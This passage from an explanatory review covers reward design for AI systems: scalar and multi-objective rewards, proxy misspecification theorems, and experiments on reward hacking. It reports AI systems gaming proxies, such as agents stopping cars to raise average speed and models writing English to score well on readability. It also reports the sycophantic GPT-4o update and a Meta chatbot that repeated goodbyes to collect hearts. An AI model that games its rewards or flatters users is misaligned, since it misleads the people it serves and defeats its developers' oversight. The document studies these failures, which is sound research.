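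No weighted sum selects plan C, but another scalar reward does. If the reward is the smaller of the two gains, given at the end of term, C gets 4 and the other plans get 0. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley discuss the drawbacks of this approach in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. The system gets no reward until the end of a run, which makes learning slow. If outcomes are partly random, the best next step also depends on the gains so far, so the state has to include them. Such a reward also works only for ESR. A school that judged itself on the smaller of its two average gains would want the coin toss, and no fixed reward makes a random policy the only best one.

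### Five axioms for a single reward

Bowling and colleagues prove that a scalar reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The preferences are between histories, which are records of everything a system observed and did, and between lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. The researchers have also published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

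| Axiom | What it requires | Goals that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or both are equally good | Values that nobody can compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Circular preferences |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Constraints on averages |
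| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Constraints on averages, strict priorities |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that event | Goals in which the past changes what is best next |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee that each history has a utility and that a lottery is worth the average utility of its histories, weighted by probability. Designers could then reward each step with the change in utility it causes, but calculating that change might require remembering everything that has happened so far.

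The fifth axiom removes the need for this memory. If an event t comes before a history h, the utility of the whole is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The reward depends only on the latest observation and action, which makes it a Markov reward.

The school's rule breaks independence, because mixing two options equally with the same third option can reverse the school's preference between them. The school prefers all reading, which gains 2 points a session, to all maths, which gains 3 but violates the 40% minimum. Mixing each option equally with all reading leaves the first unchanged but makes the second half maths and half reading. The second now gains 2.5 and satisfies the rule, so the school prefers it.

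The rule also violates continuity. The school likes the 60/40 split best, then all reading, then all maths. Continuity requires some mixture of the 60/40 split and all maths to be exactly as good as all reading. The 60/40 split alone is better than all reading, but adding any amount of all maths pushes the reading share below 40% and makes the mixture worse than all reading, so no mixture is exactly as good.

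Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. Whether this counts against constraints or against the reward hypothesis depends on how convincing the independence axiom is. In their example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads to one that gives a banana on heads, when both give chocolate on tails. The chocolate is irrelevant because it never comes together with the fruit. The school's case is different because reading sessions in one part of the mixture count towards the share that limits maths in the other. A school that cares about the overall share therefore has a reason to reject independence.

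If the school judged each week separately, every week would have its own utility, and independence and continuity could hold. The fifth axiom would still fail, because the best choice for the next session depends on how many reading sessions the week has already had. Enlarging the state fixes this, as the running tally did for the weekly quota. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same fix for a risk-averse goal in which the best action depends on earlier luck.

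Completeness has critics too. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution produces organisms suited to different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and that no single scale ranks one above the other. They object to treating these organisms as more or less successful attempts at one goal. The objection is weaker against a reward for a tutoring system, because its designers have to choose between plans anyway.

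### When several rewards reduce to one

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. That is enough for designers who only need one such policy to be optimal, but Skalse and Abate want a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. In a complex environment, training usually finds a policy that isn't optimal, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

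Under this stricter test, they prove that a goal built from several rewards can be expressed as a single reward only if a fixed weighted sum of those rewards gives the right ranking. They then work out when four common goals pass the test. The last column applies their conditions to the tutoring system, with the score gain and the reading share as its two rewards.

| Goal | When one reward is enough | Tutoring system |
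|---|---|---|
| Maximise the most important reward and use the next to break ties | Apart from rewards that are the same for every policy, any two rank policies identically or in exactly opposite orders | Enough, because the two rewards are exact opposites |
| Maximise whichever reward is lowest | One reward is never higher than any other, whatever the policy | Enough, because the reading share is at most 1 and the gain at least 2 |
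| Reach as many thresholds as possible | For each threshold, all policies reach it or none do | Not enough |
| Maximise one reward while keeping another at or above a threshold | The two rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it | Not enough |

The second row depends on the units. If the school measured gains in tens of points, the gain would run from 0.2 to 0.3 and the reading share from 0 to 1. Neither would always be lower, so one reward would no longer be enough. The last row is the school's actual rule. Under this rule, increasing the reading share is better up to 40% and worse after that, whereas a weighted sum of the two rewards rises throughout, falls throughout or stays flat as the share increases.

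Skalse and Abate also dispute the claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences. Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a utility function that grows more slowly as the total rises. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a discounted sum equal to such a utility of the original return on every conceivable run.

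In a particular environment, a reward may still be able to express an objective that depends on the past, for example if every sequence of choices leads to a different state, so that the state records the past. But the designers would have to know the environment in detail, and their reward might produce different behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, for the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start", a designer could list every state with a way back and write a reward for one environment, but no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in all environments.

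*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a workshop paper by Skalse and Abate on the same kinds of task, presents such results as a disproof of the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas. Much of the disagreement with Bowling and colleagues is about definitions. Both sides accept that a Markov reward on a fixed set of states can't express every ranking of policies, but they differ on whether every such ranking counts as a goal and whether designers may enlarge the state to express it.

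### What several rewards can add

Suppose a pupil has one session on Monday and one on Tuesday, each in one of two subjects. The school accepts the subjects in either order, but not the same subject twice. Separate rewards for each subject on each day can't rank both acceptable timetables above the other two.

To see why, suppose maths-then-reading and reading-then-maths both earn the highest possible total, say 5. Together they use each of the four daily rewards once, so those rewards add up to 10. The other two timetables, maths twice and reading twice, also use each reward once, so their totals also add up to 10. Neither total can exceed 5, so both equal 5, and all four timetables tie.

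*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) attributes such failures to requiring the reward to be Markov. Making Tuesday's reward depend on Monday's subject would solve the problem.

The school can solve this without any memory by using one reward that counts maths sessions and another that counts reading sessions, and requiring at least one of each. Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a set of rewards with minimum values can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones exactly when no unacceptable policy visits states and actions with the same frequencies as some mixture of acceptable policies. This condition holds if all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable one has the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. The number of rewards never needs to exceed the number of unacceptable policies.

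An objective must meet a stricter condition to be expressed by a single reward with a single minimum: no mixture of acceptable policies can match any mixture of unacceptable ones. The two-day timetable fails this condition because an equal mixture of the two acceptable timetables gives each subject half the time on each day, and so does an equal mixture of the two unacceptable ones.

Several rewards can therefore express objectives that a single reward cannot, but Bowling and colleagues point out that doing so breaks at least one of their axioms. Miura's method also only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and doesn't determine which acceptable policy is best. Miura leaves an algorithm for checking the conditions to future work.

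### Strict priorities

Under a strict priority, any improvement in the most important attribute outweighs any change in the others. Theorists call this a lexicographic preference because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

Under a strict priority for safety, no gain justifies extra accident risk, whereas a penalty for accidents lets a large enough gain outweigh that risk. If a serious accident subtracts 1,000 points, a system that maximises its expected total will accept an extra 0.1% risk of one for any gain above 1 point. Increasing the penalty to a million points only raises that threshold to 1,000 points.

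Giving avoiding accidents strict priority over earning points violates continuity. Suppose the possible outcomes are a safe one worth 10 points, a safe one worth 1 point, and an accident. Continuity requires some lottery between the 10-point outcome and the accident to be as good as the 1-point outcome. But any lottery with a chance of an accident is worse than the 1-point outcome, and without that chance only the 10-point outcome is left, which is better.

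In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, can be represented by giving each outcome an ordered list of utilities and comparing the lists from the first item onward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to decisions made over time. It adds an axiom called Safety First, which ranks a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, below every safe lottery. With continuity still holding among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough to rank every lottery: the probability of staying safe, and the expected utility if the system stays safe.

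Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite, discounted problem with strict priorities has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, just as with an ordinary reward. Strict priorities are easier to handle than constraints in this respect, because constrained problems lack this property, as Szepesvári's two-state example showed. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to constraints breaking both the continuity and independence axioms, while strict priorities break only continuity.

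In one route-planning problem, the shortest path crosses an unsafe region, and the agent's route depends on whether safety is treated as a strict priority, a penalty or a constraint. A strict priority for safety sends the agent around the region. A penalty for risk sends it through part of the region, because the shorter path is worth some risk. A constraint on risk can produce either route, depending on how much risk the designers permit.

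A strict priority leaves little room for other objectives. An assistant that put safety strictly first would give up any amount of usefulness for the smallest reduction in risk. Exact ties in risk are rare, so usefulness would seldom affect its choices. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only objectives that people refuse to trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon. They also note that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

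A single reward can rank safety strictly above other gains if the penalty for an accident is large enough. Suppose the accident risks of any two deterministic policies are either equal or at least one percentage point apart, and their other gains never differ by more than 5 points. With a penalty above 500 points, the safer policy always scores higher, and the other gains decide between policies that are equally safe. But if the system moves to an environment where risks can differ by as little as a tenth of a percentage point, the penalty has to exceed 5,000 points to guarantee the same ranking.

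### Making every gain in score a real improvement

A reward with a good optimum can still mislead an optimizer that hasn't reached it yet. *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (Kabra, Karzand and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in hospital ratings. Rating agencies condense hundreds of measurements into a few scores, which hospitals then try to raise. In 2003, the healthcare provider PacifiCare gave hospitals incentives to perform certain procedures, and several measurements outside the scheme got worse.

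One of the two requirements Kabra and colleagues consider is that any hospital with the best attainable score should be on the Pareto front, meaning it can't improve one measurement without worsening another. A single weighted score meets this requirement if all its weights are positive, because a hospital that could make such an improvement could still raise its score. The guarantee is fairly weak, though. In the example of the three term plans, it allows plan A, which teaches no reading.

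The other requirement is that a hospital whose scores improve should not get worse on any measurement. This may take several scores, depending on how the measurements move together. If death rates from pneumonia and COVID-19 always rise and fall together, either one can serve as the score. If reducing pneumonia deaths means using antibiotics excessively, the agency has to report both pneumonia deaths and antibiotic use, since one could improve while the other gets worse.

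More complicated relationships can give intermediate answers. In one example, a single equation links four measurements. Three scores are enough if some of the weights can be negative, but the agency needs four if better measurements must never lower a score.

The tutoring system resembles the antibiotics case because every gain in average score comes with some loss of reading. Reporting the two separately would keep that loss visible when the score rises.

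### How much a single reward loses in practice

These theorems establish whether a reward can express a goal exactly, often for every policy or every environment. An approximate reward may still be good enough for one system in one setting, so the theorems don't show that training on a single reward will fail in a given practical case. Skalse and Abate leave open whether anyone can bound the loss when a single reward replaces a multi-objective goal.

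That loss can vary widely even within the tutoring example. When all sessions are alike, all reading is the only permitted split that a fixed bonus can single out, and the school loses 0.6 points a session by it. With the ten pupils whose advantage in maths varied, a fixed bonus caused no loss.

A suitable single reward may be hard to find even when one exists. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that in some of their experiments on avoiding side effects, tuning a single-objective agent until it found a safe policy took much more time and effort than tuning a multi-objective one. They add that when people's preferences change, a system that has learned about each objective separately can adapt much faster than one trained on a combined reward, which has to learn a new policy. However, training with several objectives generally needs more computation, and the extra amount grows with the number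 of objectives.

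## Attributes left out or given the wrong weight

Even when a single reward could express an objective, designers may write a reward that doesn't, by leaving out an attribute or giving it the wrong weight.

### A model of missing attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the world by L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. The true utility U rises with every attribute. The proxy utility depends on only J of them (J < L) and rises with each of those.

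Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The attributes also share a resource limit, written C(s) ≤ 0 for a state s, where C rises whenever any attribute rises. Once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. In the model, the system can be trained with any algorithm and take any route, as long as it eventually gets as close as possible to the highest proxy utility.

By their Theorem 1, if the system settles on some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose the tutoring system has settled on a weekly plan that includes ten minutes of reading for pleasure, which keeps pupils fond of reading but adds nothing to their test scores. Replacing one of those minutes with drill would raise the score, so the original plan didn't have the highest score and the system can't have settled on it. The same is true of any plan that includes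 pleasure reading.

Even if a minute of drill adds only a thousandth of a point, the highest-scoring plan still has no pleasure reading. But the proof holds only if the system can lower the missing attribute without lowering the score. If pleasure reading improved test scores more than drill did, a system that maximised scores would keep it.

### Why the true objective can rise before it falls

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that ranks content for users. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use the sum of revenue and engagement quality as the proxy.

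If every floor is zero, the true optimum puts 5 on each of the four attributes, for a total of 20. The proxy is highest at about 7.07 each on revenue and engagement and zero on the other two, which gives a true total of about 14.1.

The table shows one possible route from a starting point to the proxy's optimum, on the assumption that revenue and engagement rise together while diversity and well-being fall together.

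| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true total rises at first because the starting point has too little revenue and engagement. At that point, a small gain in revenue lowers diversity by only a seventh of the gain. When revenue and diversity are both at 5, diversity falls by as much as revenue rises. By the time revenue reaches 7 and diversity has dropped to 1, diversity falls by seven times the gain in revenue. The proxy total rises throughout, so anyone watching only the proxy would not see when the true total starts to fall.

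The early rise isn't guaranteed. If the ranking started at 5 on everything, optimising the proxy would lower the true total from the first step. Wahi gives a numerical example with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. With one proxy, stronger optimisation first raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to about 0.40. The other proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

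### When the loss has no limit

In the ranking example, the damage stops at 14.1. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it can be arbitrarily large: for every utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have a true utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or lowers true utility below u. The floors don't count toward meeting this condition.

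Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the following result. For every utility level u, every proxy of the kind described and every attribute missing from it, fully optimising the proxy brings true utility down to u or below if that attribute's floor is low enough.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows the effect of the floor in an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. With a floor of zero for beauty, happiness and true utility are both about 4.25 at the proxy's optimum. With a floor of −100, happiness rises only to 4.32, while true utility falls to about −95.7. The system gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because beauty has no weight in the proxy.

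Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat their ranking example as a case of the theorem, but its limit on the sum of squares doesn't quite fit the model. A value of −5 uses as much of that limit as a value of 5, so pushing well-being below zero would free no resources. Even with very low floors, the proxy's optimum would leave diversity and well-being at zero.

Neth has two objections to the compactness condition. First, the condition doesn't imply that optimising the proxy will do harm in a given case, because the actual floor may be high enough to prevent it. In the happiness and beauty example with floors at zero, utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each. Second, the condition excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm under such a function too.

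Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some missing attribute is above its floor today and every attainable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that the proxy's optimum is worse than the starting point. The world that starts with 3 of each meets this condition, but the one that starts with 2 of each doesn't. For the tutoring system, the condition holds if no gain in test scores could make up for pupils losing all interest in reading. In that case, if the model's other assumptions also hold, maximising test scores will eventually leave the school worse off.

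The loss does not occur in every problem. In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Moving a unit from x to y always raises true utility by 1, so it is right to reduce x to its minimum. The loss occurs when a trade that is worthwhile at first gets steadily worse. Both theorems concern the long run, and neither shows how soon the turning point comes.

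### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a remedy that holds every missing attribute at its current value, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is also a gain in true utility. But in the ranking example, the starting point is already at the resource limit, so a system that kept diversity and well-being at 7 could achieve nothing. It is also hard to build a system that protects attributes nobody has listed.

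The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility that a small increase in it adds, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the ranking example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the starting point, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so a proxy made of revenue and engagement is the right choice. If the system lowers the missing attributes only as far as it must to raise the rewarded ones, small gains on that proxy also raise true utility. When all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop.

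Combining the two remedies leads to the true optimum. In each round, the designers reward the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes and hold the others fixed. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a round on revenue and diversity brings both to 5 and the total to 18. A round on engagement and well-being then brings those to 5 and the total to 20.

Neth replies that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth instead suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better one. This is less demanding, but someone must still notice the decline and its cause. For example, a pupil's dislike of reading might show only a year later, and the school might blame a new teacher.

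### The right attributes with the wrong weights

A reward that includes every attribute can still give them the wrong weights. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about, such as a + 2b when the true utility is 2a + b. If the attainable values are bounded, as they assume, fully optimising some such proxy will leave true utility at or below a given level if and only if some point on the Pareto front has true utility that low.

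In Cross and colleagues' restaurant example, the number of meals and customer satisfaction both matter. Buying cheaper ingredients allows more meals, and the Pareto front extends to a point with no satisfaction. A proxy can reward both attributes and still have its optimum at that point. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad proxies exist and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

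The harm done by a wrong weight depends on the shape of the Pareto front. In the ranking example the front is curved, so moderate errors in the weight do little harm.

| Weight on revenue and engagement, relative to the other two | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (correct) | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 times | 6.3 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 10 times | 7.0 | 0.7 | 15.5 |
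| Other two left out | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

Doubling two of the weights costs 5% of the true total. Leaving attributes out is the extreme case of underweighting them.

The front in the tutoring example is straight, so a wrong weight has the same all-or-nothing effect as the reading bonus. Suppose a poor test measures a reading session as worth 2 points when it is worth 4. Leaving aside the 40% rule, the best policy under the proxy is then all maths at 3 points, which loses 1 point a session. An estimate of 2.9 would cause the same loss, but an estimate of 3.1 would cause none, although it is also well below 4.

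### Nine faulty rewards from 2022

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested what happens when stronger systems train on faulty rewards. They used the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a city's COVID-19 policy and insulin treatment for diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents of different sizes on each, and measured the true reward separately. The table shows the result counts for each of their three types of proxy.

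| Type of error | What it means | Traffic example | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right attributes have the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for lane changes | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | The proxy uses a different measure for the same concept | Average speed in place of average commute time | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Scope | The proxy measures only part of the area or period | Speed only near the merge | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

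The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. In those four, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour above a certain model size. Pan and colleagues call this switch a phase transition.

In one of the sudden cases, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a highway, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller models learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger models stopped their cars on the slip road.

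Rewarding average speed can favour stopping a car instead of letting it merge. In an invented example, if the car merges, it and nine highway cars all travel at 20 metres a second. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 and the average speed rises to 22.5. Those nine cars have shorter commutes, but the stopped car never finishes its own. Its commute time can grow without limit, while its effect on the average speed is limited because its speed can't fall below zero.

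Pan and colleagues' ontological type also includes missing attributes. Their COVID-19 proxy left out political cost. Larger models imposed restrictions early, which kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the public would have faced strict rules when few people seemed ill. In the diabetes case, the proxy measured medical risk, while the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. Larger models reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after savings on emergency visits at $1,350 each.

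A proxy reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor safeguard against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation for policies early in training and for fully trained ones. It was lower after training but remained strongly positive in most cases, even where reward hacking occurred. It was negative only for the merging task with the speed proxy.

Larger models sometimes did better. One Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger models usually steered better, survived longer and scored more points. In three of four cases, misweighting also did little harm as models grew. However, in one of those three, a Riverraid proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement, longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

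### Whether stronger systems do worse

The 2022 experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Later results on language models are mixed, partly because researchers measure different things.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a model-size threshold in a coding environment, similar to the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues saw. Visible hacking appeared only in models that had also developed a measurable grasp of what the proxy evaluator would accept.

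Other tests found less hacking in stronger models. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long tasks with visible tests and then ran hidden ones. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but weak models did much worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models did somewhat worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked less, but size didn't make up for a bad reward. Rewards based only on the outcome still pushed models in the wrong direction at 32 billion parameters, while a better-designed reward improved results on average at every size. The best combination still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

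These findings are compatible because a more capable model is better at both finding exploits and doing the real task, so it may not need the exploits. On a coding task, a correct program passes both the visible and the hidden tests, so greater capability can close the gap between the two scores. But when the proxy's best score requires bad behaviour, as with the stopped cars, a model can't get the highest reward by doing the real task well.

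Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study this second situation in theory, for rewards that depend only on outcomes. They contrast an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and does no harm, with a superintelligent one, which might rearrange the world to maximise an unrelated reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward causes a catastrophe unless the designers put an impractically large amount of information about their preferences into that reward. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. This matches the rise and fall in the ranking example, but the proof doesn't establish that any current system meets the conditions.

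### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave its account of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

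When rewards are combined in a weighted sum, two changes to training can together favor a flattering answer even if neither would alone. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.20 points lower than a plain one on the primary signal. One change gives flattery an extra 0.15 points, and another gives it 0.10. With either change alone, the plain answer still scores higher, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.05. This example assumes that training adds the rewards together, which methods such as GRPO complicate.

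OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. These tests relied on users' approval, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model had become too sycophantic. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released the update.

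By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night. On April 28 it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The account is good evidence that the evaluations had a gap, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that the changes "may have played a part". It doesn't publish the weights or report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of that signal from those of memory and newer data. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

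### A controlled test of user approval

Meta ran a cleaner experiment on a similar signal (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart emoji, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this "love" reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

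| Weight on love reward | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The love reactions come from live tests with about a million prompts for each version. Only around one message in a thousand gets one, so the 9.7% rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

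The goodbyes came from the training data. Users often leave a heart when they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the higher weight on the love reward sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Han and colleagues didn't see this repetition at a weight of 0.1, although "bye" was already nearly three times as common as in the baseline. Both versions trained on the love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

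Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the love reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of love reactions. But an accurate measure of approval can still be a poor measure of the other things users need. The model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset this, but safety scores still fell in both versions.

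This experiment supports part of OpenAI's explanation, since it shows that adding weight to user approval can by itself make a model more cheerful and less helpful. It doesn't show that the thumbs signal caused the GPT-4o problem, because the model, the signal and the training method were all different.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's work on chatbot characters, reports that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers link this habit to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up for a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and kept them as one of several scores for ranking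 candidate responses.

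## How adding rewards together favours the easiest one

User approval caused problems in the GPT-4o update and in Meta's experiment because it was a poor measure of what users need. But training can neglect the most important attribute even when every reward channel measures something useful. Developers now often train language models on several channels. For a maths problem, a program might check whether the final answer is correct, whether the response follows the required format, and whether it is short enough. For code, unit tests check that the program works, and a timer rewards it for running quickly. Developers usually add the rewards from these channels into a single scalar and train on it with GRPO.

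### How GRPO uses the total

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, and a response's advantage determines how strongly training encourages it or, if negative, discourages it. If response i has a total reward of rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose one response out of eight earns a reward and the other seven earn nothing. The successful response has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38, whether the reward is worth 1 point or a thousandth of a point.

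Two answers can also get the same total by earning different rewards. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being short. In a group of four, one answer is correct but long, two are correct and short, and one is wrong but short. Their totals are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so their advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1. Training therefore discourages the long correct answer as much as the wrong one. *GDEPO* (2026) gives a general condition under which a correct answer has a negative advantage because of the other rewards.

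### When one channel varies more than another

If one channel's scores vary much more than another's, that channel largely determines the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when groups are large and the channels are uncorrelated, the correlation between channel k and the advantage is σₖ/σ, where σₖ is the channel's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. For two channels with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The model learns almost entirely from the second channel, even if people care equally about both.

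A reward may have a large spread only because of its units or noise. In one simulation, three rewards depended on nearly the same underlying value but had noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards, or learned them slowly.

MO-GRPO normalises each channel within the group before adding:

Aᵢ = sum over channels k of (rᵢₖ − mean of channel k) / standard deviation of channel k.

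With two uncorrelated channels, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues tested both methods on translating English into easily readable Japanese, using three models with about 3 billion parameters each. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was a Japanese readability score, which varied more than BLEURT. GPT-4o-mini then compared the translations with those of the untrained model, but training didn't use these comparisons.

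| Model | Training | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
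| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English, and one of its English sentences scored 0.99 for readability.

The same thing happened with Chinese. After GRPO, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. The researchers then added a large penalty for using the wrong language. GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Much of the failure therefore came from a readability score that accepted the wrong language, and adding the penalty helped almost as much as changing the training method.

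Normalising within each group may not be essential either. In the Japanese test, using a fixed mean and standard deviation for each channel, estimated once on older data, also prevented the hacking. However, these statistics differ between datasets, so fixed values can become outdated.

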